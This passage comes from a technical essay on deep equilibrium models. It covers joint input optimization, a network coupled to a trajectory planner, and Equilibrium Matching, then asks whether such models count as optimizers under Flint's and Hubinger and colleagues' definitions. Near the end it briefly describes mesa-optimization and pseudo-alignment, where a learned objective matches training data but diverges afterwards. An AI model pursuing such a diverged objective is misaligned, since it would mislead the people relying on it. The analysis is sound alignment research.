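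In 2021, Gurumurthy, Bai and colleagues, in *Joint inference and input optimization in equilibrium networks*, merged the three loops into one. Let $\ell(z, y)$ be the cost of state $z$ for a target $y$, and let $u$ be the vector from the backward equation of implicit differentiation. Each pass updates all three unknowns:

$$z \leftarrow f(z, x), \qquad u \leftarrow J^\top u + \Big(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}\Big)^{\!\top}, \qquad x \leftarrow x - \alpha\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top} u.$$

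When $z$, $u$ and $x$ stop changing, $z$ is a fixed point of the network, $u$ gives the exact gradient, and the gradient with respect to the input is zero. These are the KKT conditions for minimizing $\ell(z, y)$ over $z$ and $x$, subject to $z = f(z, x)$. The designer writes the cost, and the trained network is the constraint that links $z$ and $x$. For a nonlinear network the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so the process could also stop at a poor local minimum or a saddle point.

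A scalar example shows the benefit and the risk of the joint iteration. Let $f(z, x) = 0.5z + x$, so the fixed point is $2x$, and choose $x$ to minimize $\frac{1}{2}(z - 6)^2$ at the fixed point. The best input is 3. With $\alpha = 0.05$, each step of ordinary gradient descent requires two complete solves and multiplies the error in $x$ by 0.8. The joint iteration eventually multiplies the error by about 0.91 per pass, so a little over two passes reduce it as much as one gradient descent step. With $\alpha = 0.2$, gradient descent with complete solves converges even faster, but the joint iteration diverges because the updates to $x$ use out-of-date values of $z$ and $u$.

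Gurumurthy and colleagues therefore add a step size to each of the three updates and use Anderson acceleration. They tested the method on multiscale DEQs:

| Task | Separate solves | Joint method |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting a generator's input to a face | 7,659 ms (40 steps) | 862 ms (40 passes), 2,156 ms (100 passes) |
| Finding a change that misleads a digit classifier | 4,360 ms (20 steps) | 1,401 ms (80 passes) |

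For the generator, the joint method was about nine times as fast with the 40 passes used in training and about 3.5 times as fast with the 100 passes used at test time.

The method is fast enough to use inside a training loop. Gurumurthy and colleagues trained a generator on about 200,000 photographs of faces by searching for the best input for each image and then adjusting the weights to reduce the remaining error. Because the search and the training minimize the same loss, the final $u$ also gives the gradient for the weights, without another solve. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. For reconstructed faces, the generator scored 32.5, compared with 45.8 for a similar DEQ trained with an encoder and 36.0 for the best conventional autoencoder in their comparison. For newly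 generated faces, it scored 46.8, which was worse than the conventional autoencoder's 41.0.

In the classifier experiments, the same method looks for the change to an image, within a size limit, that maximizes the classifier's error. Training on these altered images gave almost the same protection with either method. On CIFAR-10, about 37% of images altered by the standard attack were still classified correctly. The joint problem is harder to solve than a plain DEQ, often needing 50 to 100 iterations rather than the usual 10 to 20.

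### A network coupled to a trajectory planner

Model predictive control steers a robot by repeatedly solving a short planning problem. At each moment, the controller plans the next few steps, carries out the first one and plans again. Gurumurthy, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DEQ-MPC*, combine such a planner with a network that supplies its targets. The plan $p$ consists of states $s_t$ and control signals $a_t$, and the planner minimizes

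$$\sum_t \|s_t - w_t\|_Q^2 + \|a_t\|_R^2,$$

where $w_t$ are waypoints and the matrices $Q$ and $R$ weight the errors. Constraints require the plan to obey the robot's dynamics, stay within the limits of its motors and avoid obstacles. The designer writes the cost and the constraints, and the network learns only where to put the waypoints.

In earlier differentiable planners, the network predicts the waypoints once and the solver then computes the plan. In DEQ-MPC, the network also receives the current plan and uses it to revise the waypoints. The solver then improves the plan for two iterations, and the cycle repeats. After training, six rounds were enough to bring the remaining changes and constraint violations below 0.001. Training compares all the intermediate plans, not only the last one, with those of an expert controller, which makes the gradients smoother.

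The paper presents this as minimizing the planning cost over plans and waypoints jointly, with the network's equation as a constraint. The alternation generally solves a different problem. Suppose the plan is one number with cost $(p - w)^2 + p^2$, and the network computes $w = 0.5p + 1$. For a fixed waypoint the best plan is $p = w/2$, so the alternation settles at $p = 2/3$ and $w = 4/3$, with a cost of 0.89. The plan $p = 0.4$ gives $w = 1.2$ and a lower cost of 0.80. The alternation doesn't find this plan because the solver treats the waypoint as fixed, although the network would change it when the plan changes. The resulting plan is optimal for its own waypoints, but not among all pairs that satisfy the network's equation. This may not matter in practice, because the training loss measures the plan's similarity to the expert's, not its planning cost.

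Gurumurthy and colleagues tested DEQ-MPC in simulation on tasks ranging from balancing a pole on a cart to flying a drone with a pole attached among 40 obstacles. It earned higher returns than the one-shot planners on most tasks, and its lead grew as the obstacles became larger. It also kept improving with more training data after the one-shot planners had levelled off. Computing time was similar. When both used a DEQ as the network, DEQ-MPC took 87 milliseconds per control step and the one-shot planner took 89.

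They also flew a small real drone among virtual obstacles, with three flights per method. The version of DEQ-MPC with a DEQ inside had no failures, while the version with an ordinary network and both one-shot planners failed once each. These counts contradict the main text, which lists zero failures for both DEQ-MPC versions. A difference of one failure in three flights is too small to rank the methods. The average returns were 0.93 for both DEQ-MPC versions and 0.82 and 0.86 for the one-shot planners, which is consistent with the simulations.

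### Generating images by descending a learned landscape

The planner's designer can write down what a good trajectory is. Nobody can write a formula for a realistic photograph, so a generator that works by optimization has to learn its objective. Wang and Du (2025), in *Equilibrium Matching*, train a network $g$ to act as the gradient of such an objective, with the pixels of the image as the variables. (In the larger experiments, the variables are a compressed version of the image.)

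Training mixes a real image $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to get $z = \gamma x + (1 - \gamma)\epsilon$, where γ is a random number between 0 and 1. The network receives $z$, but not γ, and has to predict

$$c(\gamma)\,(\epsilon - x).$$

This vector points from the image towards the noise, and $c$ falls to zero at $\gamma = 1$, so the slope is zero at real images. To generate an image, the program starts from noise and repeats $z \leftarrow z - \eta\,g(z)$.

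If the training set held a single image $x$ and $c(\gamma) = 1 - \gamma$, the target would equal $z - x$, the gradient of $\frac{1}{2}\|z - x\|^2$, which is smallest at $z = x$. With many images, the same noisy $z$ could have come from several of them, and the best prediction is an average of the corresponding targets. Wang and Du prove that under this ideal prediction every training image still attracts nearby states, so the update map must have many fixed points, and the starting noise determines which one is reached. The trained network evidently departs from the ideal, since the images it generates differ from their nearest neighbours in the training set.

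Flow matching, the baseline for Equilibrium Matching, trains on nearly the same mixtures but gives the network the noise level as an input. It then follows the predicted velocity for a fixed time, like a neural ODE. On 256 by 256 pixel ImageNet images, Equilibrium Matching reached an FID of 1.90, compared with 2.06 for flow matching (lower is better). Flow matching scored slightly better on two other quality measures. Most of the FID improvement came from training, since Equilibrium Matching already scored 1.93 with plain gradient descent. An accelerated form of descent lowered this to 1.90.

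With sampling by gradient descent, image quality stayed high over a wide range of step sizes, while flow matching worked properly at only one. The sampler can also stop once the predicted gradient is small. In a smaller model, stopping early cut computation by 60% and raised FID from 32.85 to 33.79.

Training does not force $g$ to be the gradient of any function, so whether the network descends an objective must be tested empirically. Wang and Du estimated the asymmetry of the Jacobian of $g$ with random probes, found values below 0.0004, and concluded that an energy exists approximately. However, these values are not normalized by the size of the derivatives, so they would also be small for a field with small derivatives and no energy.

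Wang and Du also trained versions that explicitly compute a learned energy and use its exact gradient. These produced worse images than the standard network, whose energy is only an approximate reconstruction. In a small model, the standard network had an FID of 57.5 (lower is better), while the explicit versions had 73.4 and 75.5 when trained from scratch and 63.9 when training started from the standard network. They attribute the gap to harder training, since the method needs second derivatives.

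When objectives are available, one can combine them by adding them. Wang and Du added the predicted gradients for two ImageNet categories and obtained pictures that combine, for example, a panda and a valley. Dai and Du describe the same operation for planning, where one can add terms for a new destination and new obstacles to a learned energy for plausible robot movements without retraining. Addition works only if the terms have suitable relative sizes and a solver can still minimize their sum. One can also add a gradient term to an update map that has no energy. This moves the fixed points, but as in the image reconstruction models, they are points where the two updates balance and need not minimize a combined objective.

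## Whether equilibrium models are literally optimizing systems

Some equilibrium models minimize an energy, some solve a problem a designer specified, and others converge without minimizing anything informative. Whether any of them is literally an optimizer depends on the definition. AI safety research offers two definitions that are precise enough to test. One is based on how a system's state changes, and the other on what the system computes.

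Neither source discusses equilibrium models, and no published work seems to apply either definition to them. The conclusions drawn here from those definitions are therefore open to dispute.

### A definition based on where the state goes

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even if it is disturbed along the way.

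His first example is a program that computes the square root of two by gradient descent on $(z^2 - 2)^2$:

$$z \leftarrow z - 0.001 \cdot 4z(z^2 - 2).$$

The first step moves the estimate from 1 to 1.004, and later steps approach 1.41421. If someone overwrites the estimate with a debugger while the program is running, the following steps correct it. Most programs would crash or return a wrong answer if altered this way.

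The program also simply iterates an update map, which has fixed points at √2, −√2 and 0. The map's slope is 0.984 at √2, which attracts nearby states, and 1.008 at 0, which repels them. With Flint's step size, starting values between 0 and about 15.9 lead to √2, but 20 leads to −√2, and anything above about 22.4 diverges, so his statement that the estimate can start at any number isn't quite right. The example still works, because Flint expects every basin to have a boundary.

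A bottle cap does not meet Flint's definition of an optimizing system. It keeps water in the bottle, but water outside has no tendency to move in, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. Flint also says that a feedforward network that identifies faces is an AI system but not an optimizing system.

### A definition based on what the system computes

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of options, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective function that the system represents explicitly.

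"Risks from Learned Optimization" treats being an optimizer as a property of a system's internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself runs no search. An image classifier's low error similarly results from training's search for good weights, and doesn't show that the classifier itself runs a search.

If a trained network runs a search, both the network and the process that trained it are optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and its criterion, usually the training loss, the base objective. They call the network a mesa-optimizer and the criterion its search uses the mesa-objective. A network can also be an optimizer by design, as in their example of TreeQN, a reinforcement learning agent that plans by searching a tree of possible futures.

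Each definition covers some systems that the other excludes. A growing tree is an optimizing system under Flint's definition, although it runs no search. A program that checks every plan in a list and stores the best score so far is a search-based optimizer, but it doesn't meet Flint's definition because it never recovers if someone overwrites the stored score with an enormous number.

### The argument from attraction

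With the map $0.5z + 1$, plain iteration brings every starting state to 2, even if someone overwrites the state on the way. The argument that equilibrium models in general are optimizing systems has the same form:

1. For a given input, the computation tends towards a small set of states, the fixed points.
2. It does so from a much larger set of starting states.
3. It still does so if something changes the state along the way.

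If the update map is a contraction and the solver is plain iteration, Banach's theorem guarantees that the model meets all three of Flint's conditions for an optimizing system. The iteration converges to a single target state, the basin of attraction is the whole space, and the iteration still converges to the target if the state is perturbed along the way. Flint says his concept is very close to that of a dynamical system with one or more attractors.

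A review below Flint's essay objects that the condition about disturbances is redundant, because a disturbed state still in the basin is just another starting state. The objection is correct for plain iteration, where only the state carries over from one pass to the next. Anderson acceleration and Broyden's method also store vectors from earlier steps, and a disturbance could change those too.

### A target that depends on the input

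The first premise holds for one input at a time. The fixed point of $0.5z + x$ is $2x$, so every state is the target for some input. We could instead include the input in the system, so that a configuration is a pair $(z, x)$. The update doesn't change $x$, and the fixed points are all the pairs with $z = 2x$, which form a line in the plane. Every starting pair converges to a point on this line determined by $x$.

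Both descriptions fit the definition, because Flint allows target sets with many members. For example, a growing tree that loses a branch ends up with a different shape but still reaches its full size.

He also says that optimizing systems differ in retargetability, meaning how easily a small change can give a system a new target. Changing a few memory cells can send a robot to a different destination, but no such small change will make a ball roll to a different place in a valley. An equilibrium model with input injection is like the robot in this respect, because a new input gives it a new target.

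### How wide the basin is

For most trained models, only experiments can show whether the second premise holds. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) calls a model path independent if, for a given input, it ends in the same state or the same cycle whatever state it starts from.

To measure this, they solved for the fixed points of a batch of inputs, then restarted the solver for each input from another input's fixed point. The score is the average cosine similarity between each input's old and new results.

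Path independence mattered most on problems harder than those in training. In one task, the models trained on 9-by-9 mazes and had to find paths through larger ones. In another, they trained on 32-bit strings and had to report, at each position, whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. Models with high path-independence scores generally kept improving when they ran for more iterations than in training, while models with low scores got worse.

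The link seems to be causal, at least in the task with bits. Starting the solver from random noise made the models more path independent and more accurate on harder problems, while penalizing path independence had the opposite effect. Some trained models therefore have a wide basin, and this affects their accuracy on harder problems.

The second premise can also fail in a model whose accuracy looks respectable. In *The Equilibrium Is the Initialization*, Singh (2026) trained equilibrium models whose update imitates damped mechanical motion and whose solver starts from a state supplied by another network. One task was to decide whether a path of limited length connects two nodes of a graph. Average accuracy was 61.8% whether the read-out received the solved state or the starting state, and the two states differed by less than a millionth on average. When Singh displaced the trained models'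 starting states, the solved states ended up about 7.9 units from the original ones, and accuracy fell to 56.1%.

If an update map leaves every state unchanged, its target set is as large as its basin, and the model fails Flint's definition for the same reason as the bottle cap. That may not be what happened here, because 99.9% of the solves on the graph task ran to the iteration limit, which is odd if the starting state already solved the equation. The solver may have been stuck instead. In either case, the model had no tendency to return to a target.

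### Changes to the state, the input and the weights

The third premise covers changes to the state, but not to the input or the weights. Suppose the map $az + x$, with $a = 0.5$ and $x = 1$, has settled at 2, and plain iteration continues after one of these changes:

| Change | Next three states | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| State from 2 to 3 | 2.5, 2.25, 2.125 | returns to 2 |
| Input $x$ from 1 to 1.2 | 2.2, 2.3, 2.35 | settles at 2.4 |
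| Weight $a$ from 0.5 to 0.6 | 2.2, 2.32, 2.392 | settles at 2.5 |
| Weight $a$ from 0.5 to 1.1 | 3.2, 4.52, 5.972 | diverges |

The iteration corrects only changes to the state. Changing the input or the weight usually moves the fixed point, and a large enough change to the weight makes the iteration diverge.

The correction also works only while the solver is running. If the state changes after the solver has stopped, the read-out uses the changed state.

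However, Flint's own example is no more robust. His program recovers from changes to the estimate, but if someone changes the 2 in its gradient formula to a 3, it computes the square root of three. Flint calls a system dualistic if the part that optimizes is separable from the part it optimizes. His program separates into the code and the estimate, and an equilibrium model separates into the state and the solver that updates it using the weights. A growing tree has no such division. Fragile weights therefore don't disqualify an equilibrium model as an optimizing system, although they limit how robust it is.

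### The choice of solver

Plain iteration of $-2z + 3$ moves away from the fixed point at 1, but Newton's method reaches it from any start and would return to it after any disturbance. The same weights can therefore be part of an optimizing system with one solver and not with another.

This is not a contradiction, because the system is the computer running a particular solver. A file of weights on a disk does not tend towards anything by itself. Flint insists on this boundary in his analysis of gradient descent, where the configurations are the physical states of the whole computer, not just the numbers in the algorithm.

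### Ordinary networks that also pass

A more serious difficulty is that any feedforward network passes the test once we rewrite it as a fixed-point problem with a slot for each layer's state. Take the earlier network with three layers, an input of 1 and weights of 3, whose states are 3, 9 and 27. If someone overwrites the second state with 100 before the third layer runs, an ordinary forward pass outputs 300. Repeated sweeps over all the slots correct the error, going from (3, 100, 27) to (3, 9, 300) and then back to (3, 9, 27).

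The sweeps satisfy all three premises, although Flint says that evaluating a feedforward network is not optimization. These claims don't strictly contradict each other, because the definition applies to processes, and repeated sweeps are a different process from a single pass.

But the same trick turns any calculation into an optimizing system. For instance, a program that multiplies two stored numbers and keeps writing the product to the same place would correct any change to the product. We can also enlarge the basin artificially by adding a thousand numbers to the state and resetting them to zero at every pass, which adds a thousand dimensions to the basin but none to the target set. So we learn little about equilibrium models from the fact that they satisfy the definition.

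Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree. A ball rolling into a valley recovers only from changes to its position and speed. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes a stronger optimizing system, because it can also overcome a barrier in the ball's path. An equilibrium model is closer to the ball alone, since it recovers only from changes to its state, though that state may contain 110,000 numbers.

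*Defining optimization*, an essay on the same problem, discusses such cases under the heading "Attractors as boring optimization". It observes that most definitions would include them, but that people care about optimization because it is in some sense unusual, surprising or impressive.

Under Flint's definition, a model that returns to a small set of fixed points from a wide range of states is literally an optimizing system while its solver runs. A ball in a valley also meets the definition, so calling the model an optimizing system is not very informative. Similarly, the review below Flint's essay argues that considering optimization alone puts pandemics and runaway global warming in the same category of risk as AI. The definition leaves out learning, which lets an agent steer towards an outcome without knowing in advance what world it is in.

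### Whether the solver searches for anything

Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer requires options, an objective that scores them, and a search that uses the objective. The solver's successive states could be the options. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad point out that in the language versions of Attractor Models, each state decodes to a prediction.

Plain iteration never compares one state with another, but the definition doesn't seem to require such comparisons. Hubinger and colleagues count machine learning algorithms as optimizers, and one of these, ordinary gradient descent, also keeps only one set of weights at a time and improves it.

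The obvious candidate for an objective is the fixed-point residual. A typical solver computes it at every step and stops when it is small enough. Anderson acceleration also uses it to choose the next state. The solver thus represents an explicit score and searches for states that improve it, which makes it an optimizer under a literal reading of the definition.

The residual is a very limited objective, however, because it measures only whether a state agrees with the update map. Hubinger and colleagues describe one with even less content, the behavioural objective, which is whatever an object's behaviour appears to optimize. Every object has one, and a bottle cap's is just to behave like a bottle cap. The residual has more content because the solver uses it and can fail to reduce it. But it does not favour correct fixed points over incorrect ones, since it is zero at both.

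Models with an energy are harder to classify. If the Jacobian is symmetric, each pass is a gradient step on some function $E$, but the network may never compute $E$ itself. It is then unclear whether the network represents an objective explicitly. Flint's program is a useful test because it computes the value of the objective at every step but never uses it. Deleting that calculation would leave every estimate unchanged. It would be odd if the deletion turned an optimizer into something else, so computing the gradient should probably be enough to represent the objective explicitly. But then a network could qualify just because its weights happened to be symmetric, which stretches the meaning of "explicitly".

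Some equilibrium models represent a preference among outcomes. The planner in Gurumurthy and colleagues' DEQ-MPC searches for robot movements that score low on a cost function, so the system is a search-based optimizer by design.

### Objectives acquired in training

The closest precedent for this kind of analysis concerns ordinary transformers. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, adopt Hubinger and colleagues' term and reserve it for optimization that a network acquires in training. They trained transformers to predict synthetic sequences. Their hypothesis was that while reading a sequence, the network fits a small model to it by reducing an objective such as

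$$L(\Phi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t \|s_{t+1} - \Phi s_t\|^2,$$

where $s_t$ is the observation at time $t$ and the matrix $\Phi$ predicts each observation from the previous one. For the sequence 1, 2, 4, the objective is smallest at $\Phi = 2$, which predicts 8 as the next number.

They prove that a layer of linear attention (attention without normalized weights) can take one step of gradient descent on this objective. In the example, a step of size 0.1 from $\Phi = 0$ leads to $\Phi = 1$. The construction requires each token's state to contain both the previous and current observations. In the trained transformers, the previous observation could be read almost perfectly from the first layer's output. This supports the hypothesis, but only for simple synthetic data.

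Von Oswald and colleagues also designed a "mesa-layer", which finds the best $\Phi$ exactly, with a penalty on large entries. Despite its name, it is an optimizer by design, like an OptNet layer. *MesaNet* (2025) describes a language model whose mesa-layers find the solution with an iterative method called conjugate gradient. The accuracy of this solution affects the model's predictions. In models with 400 million parameters, training with somewhat fewer than 30 solver steps raised the loss slightly, and training with only five raised it substantially.

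No comparable study of an equilibrium model seems to exist. Such a study would have to show that training had given the update map an objective about outcomes and that the states follow that objective. The closest result is Ren and Liu's count of repeated digits in HRM's Sudoku grids, but they don't claim that HRM optimizes this number.

### An inner energy and the training loss

Even if a model minimizes an energy, that energy need not be the training loss. Training changes the weights to reduce a loss that compares outputs with correct answers over many examples, whereas the solver changes the state to reduce the energy for a single input. The energy can't depend on the correct answer, because that answer isn't available when the model is in use. At best, training can place the energy's minimum at the correct answer for inputs like those in the training data.

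For example, suppose the energy is

$$E(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}(z - wx - b)^2$$

and the correct answer is $x^2$. If the training inputs are only 0 and 1, training can reach a loss of zero with $w = 1$ and $b = 0$. For an input of 2, the energy is then smallest at $z = 2$, but the correct answer is 4. With a suitable step size, gradient descent on this energy reaches its minimum from every start and recovers from every change to the state. More iterations only bring it closer to the wrong answer.

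Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the training objective on past data but not on all possible future data. They imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In later mazes with blue doors, it might competently go to other red objects instead. The toy model above has the same problem, although its designer chose the form of its energy rather than leaving it to training.

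lukstafi, in *The Given and the Found*, a blog essay about reasoning models, draws the same distinction for energy-based models. If inference descends an energy that someone wrote down, its result is correct only in the weak sense of optimizing that energy.

A state with lower energy can also have a higher loss on the training data. If the solver stops early during training, training reduces the loss at the state the solver returns, which may not be the energy's minimum. Solving more accurately can then make the predictions worse. Looped models trained with exactly five passes showed a similar effect when run for 64, though they have no known energy.

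### Five cases under both definitions

The verdicts in the first four rows apply while the computation is running:

| Model | Optimizing system (Flint) | Search-based optimizer (Hubinger and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Contraction with no energy | Yes | Only for the residual, if the solver uses it |
| Symmetric model with an energy | Yes, if the minima attract the states | Arguably, since each pass follows the energy's gradient |
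| OptNet layer | Probably, depending on its solver | Yes, by design |
| Looped model that settles | Yes, but weakly | No known search |
| Attractor Model with its solver removed | No | No known search |

The two linear maps from the section on energies, which differ by one sign, fit the first two rows. Both halve the distance to their fixed point with each pass, so Flint's definition does not distinguish them. Only the second definition could, and only if following a gradient counts as representing an objective.

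An OptNet layer clearly performs a search, but it may not recover from every disturbance, because the solver keeps multipliers as well as the output, and a bad value for either could make it fail. Some functions that such a layer computes also don't require search. For example, the earlier layer with one variable and one constraint returns the smaller of $x$ and $h$, which a program can find by comparing the two numbers.

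A looped model has the same kind of attraction as the first row, but it runs a fixed number of passes, so it has less chance to correct late disturbances. If each of five passes halves a disturbance, a change made after the first pass shrinks to a sixteenth of its size by the end, while a change made after the last pass isn't reduced at all. The model doesn't compute a residual or any other explicit score for its states. Its block might still contain a learned search of the kind that von Oswald and colleagues describe, but the fact that its state settles is not evidence of one.

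With its solver, an Attractor Model would get roughly the same verdicts as the first row, provided that its fixed points attract a wide range of states. Removing the solver hardly changes the trained language models' predictions, but it changes both verdicts, because the backbone computes its proposal in a single pass and no later step then corrects a disturbance or reduces a residual. Two systems can therefore give nearly the same outputs for the same inputs even though only one is an optimizing system. Hubinger and colleagues' definition explicitly allows this because it depends on internal structure, and Flint's allows it because the two systems respond differently to a disturbance.

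One could test this difference by overwriting the state during the solve while leaving the stored proposal intact. If the solver keeps running, the state should return to its fixed point. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad don't report such a test. Their experiments with zero and random starting states don't replace it, because they used separate small models that were also trained with those starting states. The width of the basin in the trained language models is therefore unknown.

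Singh's models also lost almost nothing without their solver, except in one run where the solver diverged. But they seem to fail Flint's definition even with the solver running, because a displaced state stayed where it was. Displacing the state, unlike removing the solver, can distinguish a backbone that has learned to start near the target from a solver that never moves the state.
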